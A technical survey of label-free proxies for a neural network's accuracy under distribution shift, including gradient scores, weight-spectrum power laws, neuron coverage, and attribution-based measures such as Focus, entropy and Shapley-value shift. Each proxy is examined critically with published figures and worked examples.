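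Unsure predictions produce large gradients. For one image with features h, the gradient for each class's weights is h times a multiplier. The multiplier is the class's probability, minus 1 if that class is the pseudo-label. When the first of three classes is the pseudo-label, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give multipliers of -0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, while more confident probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give only -0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the random draw picks the third class as the pseudo-label, the multipliers are 0.40, 0.35 and -0.75.

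When the network is confidently wrong, the pseudo-label matches its wrong answer, so the gradient is tiny. GdScore shares this weakness with average confidence, although it adds information from the features. The supporting theory is also weak. The derivation leaves out the gradients for every class except the pseudo-label, which makes one of the bounds too small by a factor of up to 2. The main bounds require an exponent of at least 1, but the experiments use 0.3.

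Xie and colleagues compared the internal signals on the same networks. These are average R² values for three networks:

| Target data | Average confidence | Feature distance | Rotation | Projection norm | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups of each class | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
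| Office-Home, new visual styles | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Office-31, images from new sources | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

GdScore leads or ties in every row, but its advantage over rotation is small on the two Office datasets. The projection norm, which works well on corrupted images, barely predicts accuracy on these two datasets. Office-31 has only three sources of images, so its R² values come from six pairs of training and test sources, which mix networks trained on different sources. The nuclear norm, which needs only the softmax probabilities, did slightly better than GdScore on Entity-13 (R² of 0.99) and worse on Office-Home (0.73).

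The choice of threshold makes little difference on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where R² stayed between 0.96 and 0.97 for every threshold from 0 to 0.9. It matters more on Office-31, where R² for one network was 0.69 with a threshold of 0.4, 0.67 with 0.5 and 0.11 with 0.8. Xie and colleagues justify using 0.5 by arguing that a prediction with lower confidence is more likely wrong than right. This argument holds only for a calibrated network, and on one Office-31 source this network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 44 points on average.

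GdScore is also a poor choice for ranking networks. Multiplying all the features in a standard network by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 would not change the logits or accuracy, but it would make the gradient ten times as large.

### Judging a network by its weights alone

The measures in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) use no data. They therefore give a network the same score for every target dataset, so they cannot estimate the effect of a shift. At best, they can rank networks or identify badly trained ones.

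The calculation starts with one layer's weight matrix W and the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. In a large random matrix, these eigenvalues stop at a fairly sharp upper edge. In a trained network, some lie far beyond it, and their density often falls roughly as a power law:

density(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

Doubling λ divides the density by 4 when α = 2 and by 16 when α = 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Averaging α over the layers gives one number for the network. *SETOL*, a theoretical account of the method, links heavy tails to good performance by assuming that the patterns useful on new data concentrate in the directions with large eigenvalues.

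Papers disagree somewhat about which values of α are good. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that computes α, and says that values from 2 to 4 indicate a well-regularised layer, lower values overfitting and higher values too little training. *SETOL* (2025) associates smaller values with better models over the wider range from 2 to 6. For this power law, the mean of the eigenvalues becomes infinite at 2, while their variance is already infinite below 3, so *SETOL* incorrectly explains the boundary at 2 as the point below which the variance becomes infinite.

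Martin and colleagues studied hundreds of published networks and found that measures of the weights' overall size correlated well with reported accuracy among well-trained networks, but often failed to separate these from poorly trained ones. Power-law measures did better at both tasks, including ordering networks within a series that shares one architecture. Comparisons across architectures are harder. Martin and Mahoney later analysed trained networks released by the organisers of a contest on predicting generalisation. The power-law measure α ordered networks of the same depth well, but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. Measures of size showed the opposite pattern.

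Another approach trains a predictor on other networks whose accuracy has been measured on labelled data. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports an R² above 0.98 for predictors that use simple statistics of the weights, and releases a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four datasets. The approach needs many networks with known accuracy, and nobody could train a comparable number of today's large models.

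More recent work is divided. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) calls tail measures surprisingly strong predictors for vision and language models and looks for a statistical explanation. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies an optimiser to produce heavier tails. On both language and image models, α fell in most layers and performance improved. This fits the theory, but changing the optimiser also changes much else about the weights, including their overall size in the language models, so the heavier tails may not have caused the improvement.

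*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) objects that the original correlations came from published models and didn't establish a quantitative relation under controlled conditions. It finds that the predictive power of spectral measures depends mainly on whether the networks differ in the quality of their training data or in their training settings. Someone choosing between downloaded models usually doesn't know which of these differs.

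*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that such measures can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the incoming weights of one such neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every answer the same, but it can change the layer's eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1. Rescaling many neurons by different amounts can therefore alter α without affecting accuracy, so a low α can't by itself guarantee a good network. The objection doesn't refute the correlations among networks trained in similar ways, since ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary rescalings.

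The power law may also be the wrong description. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* compares it with exponential, log-normal and other curves, and finds the evidence inconclusive for large models. If another curve fits equally well, α no longer has a clear meaning, and its value may depend heavily on where the fitted tail begins.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage describes how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017), by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

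neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of neurons.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. If one image activates 30 of a network's 100 neurons and a second activates 40, including 25 of the same ones, coverage is 45 per cent. DeepXplore alters unlabelled images both to cover more neurons and to make several networks disagree. It treats each disagreement as a likely fault in at least one network, so it can find candidate errors without labels.

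Neuron coverage doesn't directly measure accuracy, because a neuron can be active during a right or a wrong answer. It is used because a test set that activates more neurons should expose more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by modifying existing methods for generating adversarial images so that they also rewarded coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions concentrated on fewer classes. Li, Ma and colleagues had argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs. DeepXplore's search for disagreement could likewise find faults even if its coverage term contributed nothing.

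## Can explanations of a model's decisions stand in for its accuracy?

Attribution maps are meant to show which parts of an input led to a network's answer, which features, gradients and weights don't show directly. They could provide another proxy for accuracy. The hypothesis is that networks that use the right evidence are correct more often, so an evaluator can grade the evidence instead of the answer. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs has a good chance of working at a new hospital, but one that relies on a metal marker that one hospital puts on the X-rays of its sickest patients will probably fail elsewhere.

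The hypothesis has exceptions in both directions. A network can use the lungs and still misread them, and a network that relies on the marker is right for as long as the marker goes with the disease. Five designs try to use explanations anyway, and they differ in what they need besides the network and the unlabelled target data:

| What the evaluator examines | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
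| Overlap between attribution maps and the relevant part of the image | Regions marked by people |
| Attribution to a suspected shortcut | Knowledge of the shortcut |
| Change in attributions from source to target | Source inputs |
| Contribution of each feature's shift to the expected loss | Labelled source data, and a shift that preserves labels |
| Stability of a prediction when important features change | Nothing |

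### Comparing attribution maps with marked regions

Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, compared attribution maps with regions that people had marked. They measured explanation quality by AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. A random map scores 0.5.

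The researchers trained seven networks on each of two datasets and used four methods to explain their answers. One dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird. The other has 534 photographs, and the task is to decide whether each one shows a kahikatea, a conifer from New Zealand. Experts marked the pixels that belong to the trees.

Accuracy and explanation quality had a positive Pearson correlation across the seven networks for every method. The table also gives the correlations without AlexNet, the least accurate network on both datasets, calculated from the published figures:

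| Explanation method | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees | Trees, without AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | -0.03 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | -0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

AlexNet was right on 50 per cent of the bird photographs, and the other six networks on 61 to 77 per cent. Explanation quality separates AlexNet from the other six but is almost no help in ranking those six. On the tree photographs, the relation still holds without AlexNet, but the accuracies are very close, with the best network getting 106 of the 108 test images right and the worst 100. With only seven networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and just one of the eight original correlations does.

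The result for a single network can also depend heavily on the explanation method. On the birds, VGG-11 had the second-worst explanations of the seven networks according to Guided Grad-CAM and the best according to GradientShap, although its predictions were the same in both cases. On the trees, Inception-V3 was 95 per cent accurate, but its backpropagation maps scored 0.47, slightly worse than random maps. Either the network used something other than the trees or the maps didn't reflect what it used, and the score doesn't show which.

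Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. The correlation between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.21 to 0.97 on the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 on the trees. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated over time.

Their model-selection test is more informative. They trained each network on a fifth of the tree photographs and scored its 50 snapshots on a tenth of them, about 53 images, using

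score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × explanation quality.

They then compared the scores with accuracy on the remaining photographs and averaged the results over ten random splits. Explanation quality alone (α = 0) correlated with test accuracy at 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the network. Accuracy on the 53 images alone (α = 1) correlated at 0.74 to 0.87, and the best mixture of the two at 0.79 to 0.88. Compared with accuracy alone, the mixture raised the correlation by 0.06 for AlexNet and by less than 0.02 for each of the other networks.

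For six of the seven networks, the snapshot chosen by explanation quality alone was up to 5.3 points less accurate than the one chosen by accuracy. The best mixture of the two gained up to 0.9 points over accuracy alone, but finding the best α required the test results. With equal weights, the average gain was only 0.2 points. For AlexNet, marking a tenth of the validation images, about five, worked as well as marking all of them. Five marked images may be enough, but differences this small may also be mostly noise.

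Marked regions are a kind of label. An expert who outlines a kahikatea in a photograph has already identified the tree, so the evaluator could just measure accuracy. A box around a bird provides less information because it doesn't name the species, and drawing it takes no expertise. But the box can't reveal the most likely error, in which the model uses the right part of the photograph but confuses two similar species.

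### Accurate networks with poor explanations

A much larger experiment found a weaker link between accuracy and explanation quality. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, trained 100 copies of each of five network configurations on each of nine tasks. The networks classify sets of 250 items. In one task the items are images of handwritten digits, and a set is positive if it contains a 3. In other tasks the items are simulated points or measurements of tumour cells, or the label depends on two kinds of item.

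The networks give each item an attention weight, which determines how much it contributes to the weighted average used to compute the answer. Haab and colleagues built the sets, so they knew which items mattered. They scored each network by the probability that an important item gets a higher weight than an unimportant one.

The average rank correlation between accuracy and this score was at most 0.12 on seven of the nine tasks, and 0.50 and 0.65 on the other two. On two of the seven, every network was 100 per cent accurate, so accuracy could not correlate with the score. Explanation quality could vary widely even among accurate networks. In one configuration, the best and worst scores among the most accurate tenth of the copies differed by 0.83.

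A poor score doesn't always mean that a network used the wrong evidence. In the task with the 3s, about half the images in a positive set are 3s. A network could give all 250 images the same weight and still recognise every positive set, because an average with so many 3s looks very different from one with none. Its attention would score 0.5, even though the equal weights would accurately describe how it combined the images.

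### Looking for a known shortcut

An evaluator who can't mark the right evidence may still know what a model should not rely on. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, use this knowledge to rank language models on unfamiliar data. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This fails for "The nurse near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept". The ranking works as follows:

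1. Choose a shortcut that the models may have learned.
2. Define a factor, a number computed from the attributions that is high when a model relies on the shortcut. In the example, it could be the total attribution on the shared words.
3. Average the factor over ten target examples for each model.
4. Rank the models from the lowest average to the highest.

The attributions explain the models' own predictions, so the ten examples don't need labels. The natural comparison is to label the same ten examples and rank the models by accuracy. Singhal and colleagues repeated both procedures on hundreds of random samples and counted how often each put a pair of models in the right order. HANS contains sentence pairs that defeat shortcuts like the one above. PAWS contains pairs of questions that differ by a swap of words, such as how a good person becomes bad and how a bad person becomes good, and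 the task is to decide whether they mean the same. The figures are percentages of pairs in the right order:

| Target data | Accuracy on ten examples | Best factor | Other factors | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7 | 91.4 | 57 to 76 | 9.2 |
| HANS, shared word sequences | 90.6 | 91.3 | 50 to 69 | 40.4 |
| HANS, shared clauses | 81.6 | 87.1 | 51 to 75 | 52.8 |

The best factor was slightly better than accuracy on all three datasets, without using labels. Average confidence ranked the PAWS models in almost exactly the reverse order, perhaps because a model that relies on shared words gives its wrong answers high confidence.

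Factors are most useful when two models have similar accuracy, because a test on ten examples often can't show which is better. On a synthetic dataset, one factor always ranked a 98 per cent accurate model above a 95 per cent accurate one, while accuracy on ten examples did so only 58 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, both will get all ten examples right in almost half the samples.

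These results come from favourable conditions. The best factor in each row suited the dataset's known shortcut, and the wrong choice gave worse results. Another factor based on the swapped words in PAWS got only 76 per cent of the pairs right. The models also shared an architecture and differed mainly in how much target data Singhal and colleagues had added to their training, so they differed in little besides their reliance on the shortcut.

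When two models had different architectures, a factor often ranked the same model higher whichever ten examples were used, but that model was not always the more accurate one. One factor, which compares the attributions of the words that two questions share, always wrongly ranked a RoBERTa model with 69.7 per cent accuracy on PAWS above an ELECTRA model with 80.5 per cent. It almost always correctly ranked another RoBERTa model, with 82.9 per cent, above a DeBERTa model with 71.8 per cent. Ranking these pairs by accuracy on ten examples gave the right order 77 and 67 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a few examples may be the more reliable guide when architectures differ.

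### Watching explanations change

Most evaluators of deployed models have neither marked regions nor a list of shortcuts. They can still check whether the explanations have changed since training. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, do this for data in tables:

1. Compute the Shapley values of the model's predictions on held-out source data and on the target data. Each example gives a list with one number per feature.
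2. Train a second classifier to tell the source lists from the target lists.
3. Measure its AUC on lists it hasn't seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference.
4. If the AUC is clearly higher, examine the classifier's coefficients to see which features' contributions have changed.

Monitoring a model's Shapley values can detect changes that simple monitoring of the inputs misses. In a simulation with 50,000 examples per dataset, a model predicted the product of two features, which kept their individual distributions but became slightly correlated. Separate tests of the two features detected no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests of their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A classifier trained on the inputs also detected the change, but monitoring Shapley values raises fewer false alarms. If a feature that the model ignores shifts, the inputs change but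 the feature's Shapley value stays at zero.

Explanations can also reveal changes in the data that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and the two then swap ranges. The sums are distributed as before, but each feature's Shapley values move to a completely different range. A change in the distribution of predictions, however, must also change the explanations, because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

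The same example shows why detecting a change is not enough to estimate accuracy. If the true value is also the sum of the two features, the swap leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, even though the detector can separate the two datasets perfectly.

Accuracy can also fall sharply without a change in the explanations. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, acknowledges that this can happen when the relation between features and labels changes but the inputs don't. Suppose a model has correctly learned to predict 3a + b, and the true value then becomes a + 3b. The Shapley values stay the same because they depend only on the model and the inputs, but the predictions are now wrong whenever a and b differ. Garg and colleagues' impossibility proof therefore applies to explanations too.

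The claims for the method have become more modest. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper also titled *Explanation Shift*, presented it as a way to detect and quantify falling performance. In their example, the explanations changed when the relation between features and labels changed, but only because they trained a second model on the new labels. The 2023 paper says that the method can't predict a loss of performance.

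The 2023 paper's experiment on real data fits this narrower aim. A model was trained on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people travel more than 20 minutes to work. Among the 2018 datasets, the explanations had changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the change. The model's owner can use this to decide where to look first, but not to work out how many of the predictions for Puerto Rico are wrong.

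### Estimating labels before explaining

Companies already monitor attributions in practice. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, note that Amazon's and Google's monitoring tools treat changing attributions as a sign that performance may be falling. They object that nobody knows when this sign is reliable, and that small changes to an input can alter its attributions. Their own method, explanatory performance estimation, estimates the loss first and explains it afterwards:

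1. Pair target examples with source examples so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is known as optimal transport.
2. Give each target example the label of its source partner, and compute the model's loss with these labels.
3. Replace some features of the target example with its partner's values, which undoes the shift for those features, and compute the loss again.
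4. Use Shapley values over many such replacements to divide the change in loss among the features.

In one example, a zigzag line across the image made a network read a handwritten 4 as a 9. The explanation method highlighted only the part of the line that closed the top of the 4. A technician could conclude that this part caused the error.

The loss estimate relies on the assumption that the shift changes the inputs but hardly affects their labels, as dirt on a camera lens does. Decker and colleagues prove that the estimate is within 2ε of the true loss if the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the label probabilities of any input change by at most ε. The proof applies to the true correspondence between source and target, so wrong pairs add error. In their tests with simulated camera faults, more than 85 per cent of the transferred labels were correct, so an accuracy estimate based on such labels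 could be off by almost 15 percentage points in the worst case.

Pairing source and target X-rays produces wrong labels under label shift, when the proportion of each class differs between the two datasets. Suppose the datasets are the same size, so that each source X-ray has exactly one partner. If half of the source X-rays show pneumonia but only 20 per cent of the target X-rays do, at least 30 per cent of the target X-rays must get the wrong label, however good the distance measure is.

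Decker and colleagues also tested whether a change in a pixel's attribution shows that the shift in that pixel did harm. They undid the simulated faults for groups of pixels and correlated the change in loss with those pixels' scores. Across four image datasets and eight kinds of fault, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.82 for their method. For the change in ordinary attributions between an image and its partner, they were between -0.01 and 0.32, mostly below 0.1. The simulated faults didn't affect the true labels, which suits their method, but the results still give reason to doubt that a change in attributions indicates a loss of accuracy.

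This method estimates performance entirely from the transferred labels, and the attributions only divide that estimate among the features. So none of the designs described so far estimates accuracy from attribution maps alone. To do that, an evaluator needs a property of the explanation that can be measured without an outside standard, such as its concentration or the stability of the prediction it explains.

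### Testing single predictions

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) uses stability to decide whether to trust a single prediction. The method makes altered copies of the input and scores the prediction by the share of copies for which the network gives the same answer, so 90 out of 100 gives a score of 0.9. An image has too many pixels to try every change, so the method uses attributions to make important pixels more likely to be altered.

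Jha and colleagues stress that their method needs only the trained network, with no training data, additional models or separate calibration step. In their experiments, it gave low scores on adversarial images and on data unlike the training data, where the network's accuracy was also low.

The score measures stability, though, and a stable answer can be wrong. A network that answers "healthy" for every X-ray would score 1 on all of them, even if half the patients are ill, because no alteration changes its answer. A correct answer can also be unstable. If a correct diagnosis depends on one small lesion, the method is likely to alter the pixels that show it, which may change the answer. Like average confidence, the average score over a target dataset can therefore differ from the network's accuracy.

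## Does a more focused explanation mean a better model?

An evaluator can compute the concentration of an attribution map from the map alone, without marked regions, suspected shortcuts or source data. The two usual measures both start by turning the map into shares: take the absolute score of each of the N cells or pixels and divide it by the total, so that the shares p₁ to p_N add up to 1. The entropy of the map is

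H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and its Gini coefficient, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest, is

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) pᵢ / N.

Entropy is 0 bits when one cell has the whole score and log₂ N bits when all N cells have equal shares. The Gini coefficient is 0 for an even map and almost 1 when a single cell has the whole score. A concentrated map therefore has low entropy and a high Gini coefficient.

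Preferring compact maps is reasonable, because readers learn very little from a map that highlights most of the image. Gradients are also noisy, and the noise spreads small scores over pixels that hardly affected the prediction, so a compact map may contain less noise. These are reasons to prefer one explanation to another, but using compactness to judge the network also requires assuming that good networks rely on small parts of the image.

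*TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) comes close to assuming that a more focused explanation means a better model. To evaluate the safety of image classifiers, it tests whether small changes to an image alter the classifier's answer, computes the entropy of integrated-gradients maps, and measures drift, which is how much a map changes when a blurred starting image replaces the blank one. The paper treats low entropy as a sign of focused and more interpretable reasoning, but presents this as a hypothesis.

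### A watermark in a hundred cells

Suppose an image has 100 cells. A horse fills 25 of them, and a watermark fills 4 cells in a corner. One network recognises horses by the horse and another by the watermark. Both attribution maps are perfectly faithful, with the score spread evenly over the cells that the network uses. The watermark map has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the horse map has log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. Here are the two maps with two others for comparison:

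| Map | Entropy, in bits | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the 4 watermark cells | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Even over the 25 horse cells | 4.6 | 0.75 |
| Half on one cell, half spread over the other 99 | 4.3 | 0.49 |
| Even over all 100 cells | 6.6 | 0 |

By both measures, the network that relies on the watermark has the better map. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the maps are already perfect. The formulas use only the sizes of the shares, so moving the four cells from the corner to the horse's head would change neither number. The measures can also contradict each other. The third map is more concentrated than the horse map according to entropy, but much less concentrated according to the Gini coefficient.

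Real classifiers do learn shortcuts like this one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small line of text giving their source, and the attribution maps highlighted this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The maps were useful because someone looked at where the score was, whereas their low entropy alone would have counted in the classifier's favour.

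Favouring low entropy can also penalise a good network, because some evidence really is spread out, such as the signs of a disease that affects both lungs. Entropy also changes with the camera's distance. If the photographer steps closer and the horse fills 50 cells instead of 25, the entropy of a perfect map rises from 4.6 to 5.6 bits.

### Entropy and accuracy in TriGuard

Mahato and colleagues trained five architectures on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They added a penalty on the entropy of the gradients during training, and they also report results for four of the architectures without it. They don't correlate entropy with accuracy, but their published figures give these rank correlations:

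| Dataset | With the penalty, five networks | Without it, four networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.7 | -0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | -0.4 | 1.0 |

Four of the six correlations between entropy and accuracy are positive, whereas all six would be negative if low entropy were a sign of an accurate network. Among the five MNIST networks trained with the penalty, the one with the lowest entropy was 90 per cent accurate, and the other four were 97 to 99 per cent accurate. The correlations are weak evidence because each comes from only four or five networks. They don't prove that high entropy is good, but they give no reason to choose the network with the lowest entropy.

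Across all 15 networks trained with the penalty, entropy had a Pearson correlation of -0.45 with the error on adversarial images. Networks with more spread-out maps tended to be somewhat harder to fool, again the opposite of what one would expect if low entropy were good. With only 15 networks, though, a correlation of this size isn't significant at the 5 per cent level. Several networks also had an adversarial error of 0 per cent even without the penalty, which is surprisingly low for networks with no special protection and may mean that the attack was weak.

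Pooling the datasets creates another problem, because the highest possible entropy depends on the size of the input. It is 11.6 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and 9.6 bits for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. Some of the higher entropy on CIFAR-10 may just reflect the larger input. On MNIST, the shape of the digit also matters. With a black starting image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel doesn't change. Only the pixels that make up the digit can receive a score, so a thin 1 leaves less room for a spread-out map than a thick 8, whichever network made the prediction.

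### One network, very different concentrations

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) applied six attribution methods to six ImageNet networks. Changing the method doesn't change a network's accuracy, so any difference in concentration between two maps of the same prediction comes from the methods. Their method, ERIG, limits how much of the score can go to a few large gradients. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

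The table gives results for one network, a vision transformer. Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its maximum, so lower values mean more concentration. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over several cut-offs for what counts as highlighted.

| Method | Gini coefficient | Normalised entropy | Overlap with the object |
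|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.93 | 0.921 | 0.007 |
| ERIG | 0.84 | 0.823 | 0.120 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.054 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.65 | 0.998 | 0.115 |

IDGI had the highest Gini coefficient on five of the six networks and the worst overlap on all six, because much of its score fell on a few isolated pixels. SmoothGrad had the lowest Gini coefficient on every network, but its overlap was always second or third best.

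Entropy gave a different order, ranking ERIG as the most concentrated method on all six networks, and ERIG also had the best overlap on all six. Myana and colleagues conclude that concentration can be a by-product of removing noise but does not measure noise removal. They point out that shuffling a map's pixels turns it into meaningless speckle without changing its entropy or Gini coefficient. The two measures may disagree partly because the researchers computed entropy from a greyscale version of each map and the Gini coefficient from a different rendering.

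### The Focus score

The Focus score sounds like another measure of concentration, but it measures location. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic. Two show a target class, such as cats, and two show other classes. They then compute an attribution map for the target class:

Focus = positive attribution on the two target photographs / positive attribution on the whole mosaic.

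A map unrelated to the class should have a Focus score of about 0.5, because the target photographs fill half the mosaic. A map with all its relevance on one pixel has an entropy of 0 wherever that pixel is, but its Focus score is 1 if the pixel is in a target photograph and 0 otherwise. Grad-CAM maps had an average Focus score of 0.94 for a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and 0.49 for the same architecture with random weights.

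Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the score loosely followed accuracy across three architectures and four datasets. AlexNet was the least accurate network on every dataset and always had the lowest Grad-CAM score. But ResNet-18 always had a higher Grad-CAM score than VGG16, which was slightly more accurate on two of the datasets. SmoothGrad's scores were between 0.50 and 0.58 for every network. Since SmoothGrad overlapped well with objects in the ImageNet experiment, it probably highlights objects of any class.

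The photographs in the mosaics need class labels, so the score is more useful for finding shortcuts than for estimating accuracy. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, part of the attribution for "peacock" fell on a round patch on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus score was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which the patch was hardly visible. But the score would not reveal that a model relies on a watermark that appears only on horse photographs. All of the attribution would fall inside those photographs, so the Focus score would be 1.

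*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) also counts negative attributions, which should fall on the other classes. This gives counterparts of sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, but requires the same kind of labelled mosaic.

### Convincing maps from networks that have learned nothing

Some attribution methods depend surprisingly little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Any concentration measure computed from such maps would give a trained and an untrained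 network almost the same score.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than chance on test images. Their integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still clearly showed the digit. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a network, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

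In the first test, once the last layers were random, the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients no longer matched the originals, but the absolute values still resembled them. TriGuard computes entropy from absolute values, so it discards the signs, which are the part of the map that depended most clearly on what the network had learned.

Training can also change the maps with little loss of accuracy. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this by fine-tuning image classifiers with a penalty based on their attribution maps. The maps then highlighted a region chosen in advance, such as the edge of the image. A developer who knows that an evaluator rewards compact maps could use the same technique to produce them.

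TriGuard's entropy penalty also changes explanations through training, though it is not meant to deceive. For a small network on MNIST, the strongest penalty reduced drift from 16.6 to 1.7 and accuracy only from 98.5 to 97.9 per cent. Its effect on entropy is less clear. Mahato and colleagues designed the penalty to make maps sparser but say it consistently made them more dispersed. In the 12 cases they report with and without it, however, entropy rose in six and fell in six. The drift result is also uncertain, because elsewhere they report a drift of 2.9 for the same architecture without the penalty.

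### Resolution and trivial maps

The concentration of a Grad-CAM map depends on the layer it comes from. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer typically has a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, while earlier layers may have 56 by 56. Suppose a map covers a quarter of the image evenly. Its entropy is 3.6 bits on the 7 by 7 grid and 9.6 bits on the 56 by 56 grid. Dividing by the maximum entropy for each grid still gives different values, 0.64 and 0.83.

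Evaluators usually enlarge the coarse map to the size of the photograph, but each original cell still covers 32 by 32 pixels. The map for a network that relies on a tiny watermark would therefore show a broad blob, and it might look almost the same as the map for a network that relies on a larger object.

Scores designed to judge explanations can also reward useless maps. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class score falls, so a map of ones, which leaves the image unchanged, gets a perfect result. Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights, so a map of zeros gets a perfect result. A combined score called ADCC was meant to prevent both problems by taking the harmonic mean of one minus Average Drop, one minus Complexity, and coherency, which is high if the map stays the same when the method explains the masked image.

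Domeniconi and colleagues tested ADCC with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map does little more than halve the brightness. If the network's class score doesn't fall, Average Drop is 0, coherency is 1 and Complexity is about 0.5, so

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75.

This map scored about as well as real attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Domeniconi and colleagues propose a replacement, ARCC, which uses a test that removes pixels in order of importance instead of Average Drop. ARCC gives such maps low scores, but it evaluates only the explanation, not the network.

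### People judging explanations

People who inspect the maps can consider location as well as compactness, but they often misjudge whether a prediction is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

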